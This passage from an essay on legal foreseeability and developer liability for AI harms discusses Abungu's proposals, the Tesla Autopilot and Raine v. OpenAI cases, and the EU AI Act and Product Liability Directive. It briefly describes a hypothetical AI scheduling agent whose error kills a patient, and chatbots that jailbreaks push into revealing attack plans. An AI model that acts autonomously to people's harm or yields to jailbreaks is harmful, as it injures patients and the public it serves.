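Abungu imagines a hospital that lets an AI agent schedule operations. The agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. The family's lawyer will say that a scheduling error harmed a patient, and that any developer could have foreseen this. The developer's lawyer will say that the agent's planning method interacted with this hospital's data in a way nobody had seen before. Both descriptions may be true. Of the three levels of foresight, the family's description concerns the kind of harm, and the developer's concerns the route to it.

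The outcome can therefore depend on the state where the family sues. Courts in Oregon effectively presume that the developer owed a duty. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska start from the same presumption but allow strong policy reasons to defeat it. New York's courts look closely at the particular facts, and a judge there might accept the developer's description and dismiss the claim before a jury hears it.

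Two other legal scholars, Gabriel Weil and Maarten Herbosch, favour the broader description. As Abungu reports their views, Weil would hold a developer liable if it could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific harm. Herbosch argues that a foreseeable category of harm is enough, and that negligence law needs only limited refinements to deal with AI. Their approach fits what developers have been able to foresee in practice. Microsoft expected people to abuse Tay but missed the attack that worked. A rule requiring developers to foresee the exact attack would excuse almost every such failure.

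### Opacity as a design choice

Many scholars treat the opacity of AI systems as a reason to doubt that anyone is at fault, because a reasonable person could not be expected to predict what a system will do if the people who built it cannot. Abungu replies that developers chose to build opaque systems. They could have used simpler models, such as decision trees, whose steps a person can follow, but they preferred the accuracy of deep learning. They also chose to let agents act without asking permission. On this view, developers should not escape liability by pointing to unpredictability they accepted in return for better performance.

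Abungu would therefore relax the test at the duty stage. When deciding whether the developer of an autonomous agent owed a duty, courts would treat as foreseeable any personal injury from the agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended). The patient's family would not have to show that anyone could have predicted the scheduling error. A jury would still decide whether the developer had been careless and whether that carelessness was closely enough linked to the death.

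The argument about design choices is stronger for some systems than for others. A bank can often choose a simpler credit-scoring model and lose a little accuracy. No decision tree can do the job of a general-purpose chatbot, so a company that wants to offer such a chatbot must decide whether to release an opaque system at all. The company can still choose where to release the system and how much to let it do alone. For example, the hospital's agent could have proposed a schedule for a nurse to approve.

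Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that people can't instinctively predict harmful AI behaviour, because AI systems sound human but fail in ways that humans do not. Developers could learn more by testing, but Rane argues that they have the least incentive to do so. The interviews described earlier are consistent with this, since none of the 20 computer scientists proactively looked for unintended consequences.

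The legal standard affects whether developers have a financial incentive to look for faults. Suppose a $1 million test would reveal whether a system has a certain dangerous fault. There is a 10% chance that it does, in which case injured people would claim $50 million. If courts excuse developers who did not know about a fault, the developer saves money by not testing. If courts ask what a reasonable developer would have found out, skipping the test creates an expected liability of $5 million, which is more than the test costs.

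Rane proposes that courts presume AI behaviour to be less predictable than human behaviour, and let developers rebut such presumptions with published analyses and independent tests. The tests should cover a representative sample of how people actually use the system, but no such sample exists until people have used it.

### Whether liability would have a limit

If every injury from misuse counts as foreseeable, a developer might seem to become an insurer for everything its customers do. The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, whom Abungu discusses, object more generally to duties that ignore foreseeability. They argue that such duties are unreasonably burdensome and unlikely to make anyone more careful, because nobody can take precautions against something they can't foresee. Others worry that developers will abandon useful products.

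Abungu answers that developers who owe a duty are not automatically liable. They could still win by showing that they had taken reasonable care or that the injury was too remote. The proposal also covers only personal injuries caused by highly autonomous agents. The prospect of liability might encourage general precautions, such as making models more transparent, even if nobody could have foreseen a particular failure.

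A jury could use tests of a developer's safeguards to help decide which misuse was foreseeable. If a stranger found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's final filter design and used it to hurt somebody, the company could cite its testers' long, unsuccessful search for one as evidence of reasonable care. A developer whose chatbot revealed attack plans in response to common jailbreak techniques would have a harder time showing that it had taken such care.

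This limit is real but less predictable than a judge's ruling that no duty exists. Developers would have to take more cases to trial or settle them, and two juries might disagree about similar facts. Jurors must also judge the defendant by what it knew or should have known at the time, but they know the outcome, and Fischhoff's experiment suggests that people find it difficult to ignore the outcome even when they try.

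### Blaming the driver in *Benavides v. Tesla*

A Florida case about Tesla's Autopilot, a driver assistance system, tested whether a company could avoid liability by blaming a careless user. The facts appear in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. He had pressed the accelerator, which overrode the system's limit of 45 miles per hour and took the car to 62. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

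Tesla asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to reject the design claim without a trial, arguing that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. He had admitted that he was responsible for driving safely and that he would have seen the signs if he had looked up. Bloom refused in June 2025. She held that an injury can have more than one proximate cause and that the victims had enough evidence that Autopilot's design encouraged drivers to rely on it too much.

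Much of that evidence concerned what Tesla could have known. Tesla stated in its manual that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but drivers could use it on a two-lane country road. In 2017 federal accident investigators had recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for, and the victims' experts testified that General Motors already did so. Tesla's records showed that Autopilot had locked McGee out 23 times in three months for inattention. He often got it back by pulling over, putting the car in park and setting off again. Tesla therefore had warning of this kind of harm and how it could happen.

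The design claim was for strict product liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. Foreseeability still mattered, because one of Florida's tests is whether a product is as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Florida law also has a limit similar to the one Abungu describes. A manufacturer doesn't have to insure people against every foreseeable accident or choose the safest possible design.

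In August 2025, the jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million (Bloomberg Law, *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)*, 2025). It found the driver, McGee, 67% responsible and Tesla 33% (Marquette Law School, 2025). About $200 million of the award was punitive damages, and the remaining $43 million or so was Tesla's third of roughly $130 million in compensation. Rane writes that the jury found Tesla's attempt to shift the blame unconvincing, but the jury gave McGee twice as much of the blame as Tesla and rejected only the claim that he deserved all of it.

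Tesla argued afterwards that carmakers "do not insure the world" against reckless drivers (Tesla North, *Tesla Appeals $243 Million Autopilot Crash Verdict*, 2025). Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 and said the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla then took the case to a federal appeals court. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to overturn the verdict or reduce the punitive damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objected that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not industry standard. The appeal was still pending that summer, so the verdict may not stand.

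### Unforeseeable use in *Raine v. OpenAI*

OpenAI has also blamed a user in a case over that user's death. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Their complaint denies that his death was an "unforeseen edge case", as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports. It also alleges that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

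OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT did not cause Raine's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that Raine had shown risk factors for years before he used the chatbot, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI argued in the alternative that any harm resulted from his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" (quoted in Futurism).

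Defence lawyers routinely plead every argument they might need, so the list doesn't show which one OpenAI will rely on. Some of the arguments also conflict with each other. OpenAI said that Raine had broken its terms of service, but a company that forbids a use has presumably thought of it. The 100 referrals may persuade a jury that OpenAI took care, but they are also evidence that it had foreseen conversations about suicide. OpenAI would probably have to describe the use more narrowly to call it unforeseeable, for instance by how Raine kept the conversation going after each referral.

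A court may take years to decide what OpenAI should have foreseen. Early in 2026 the Superior Court of California (2026) considered a petition to combine Raine's case with others from San Francisco, San Diego, Alameda and Los Angeles counties. A judge granted it and paused the cases until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the claims. These rulings concerned only how to organise the lawsuits, which numbered 33 by 1 December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

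### Misuse in the EU's AI Act

Under the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, foreseeability matters before anyone is hurt. Article 3 defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". The user need not mean any harm, so the term is wider than Anderljung and Hazell's definition of misuse. A manager who rejects job applicants on a computer's score alone, when the instructions say to read every application, would be misusing the system in this sense.

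The definition does not specify how hard a developer must look. Software such as Farsight can suggest uses that developers would otherwise miss. As such tools become common, a regulator could reasonably expect developers to foresee more.

Article 9 applies the definition to high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimate how serious they are under both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and adopt measures against them. It must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance. These duties cover only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by giving users adequate information.

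The provider must also repeat its risk assessment throughout the system's life. Article 72 requires it to collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale, and to include any new risks in that assessment. Under Article 73, it generally has up to 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, or less if someone has died. The Act therefore doesn't rely on providers foreseeing everything before release.

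The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most of these duties, and 2 August 2027 for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Providers should check the current consolidated text before relying on either timetable.

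The EU AI Act does not automatically treat a general-purpose chatbot as high-risk, and a definition based on intended purpose is little help with a product intended for almost anything. Since 2 August 2025, separate rules in the Act have required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing and to assess and reduce large-scale risks.

### Products that keep learning

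The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers compensation claims after an injury. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people must show that a product was defective and caused their injury, but they do not have to show that the manufacturer was careless.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and the effect on it of any ability to keep learning after release. According to the preamble, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. The preamble also states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Abungu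 argues for a similar principle in American law.

Manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect. The test is the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge, not what the company knew, so a developer cannot secure the defence by avoiding tests. The relevant period continues for as long as the product is under the manufacturer's control, which can include being able to supply updates. If researchers publish a dangerous flaw in a chatbot a year after its release, and the developer still controls the chatbot, it can no longer call the flaw undiscoverable. Courts will have to decide what counts as discoverable when a more powerful AI model can find flaws that earlier tools missed, as happened with Firefox. Member states may remove the defence under certain conditions.

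The directive also helps claimants when a system is opaque. If technical complexity makes a defect or its effect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer may then try to rebut the presumption.

When someone else's conduct contributes to the damage, the manufacturer still owes the victim the full amount. Under this rule, a carmaker in Tesla's position would owe Angulo all of his compensation rather than a third, though it could try to recover part of it from the driver. A court can reduce the award if the injured person was at fault, but a company can't use its terms of service to exclude liability.

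The directive provides compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so the retired teacher in Leipzig could not use it to recover her €9,000 from the translation company.
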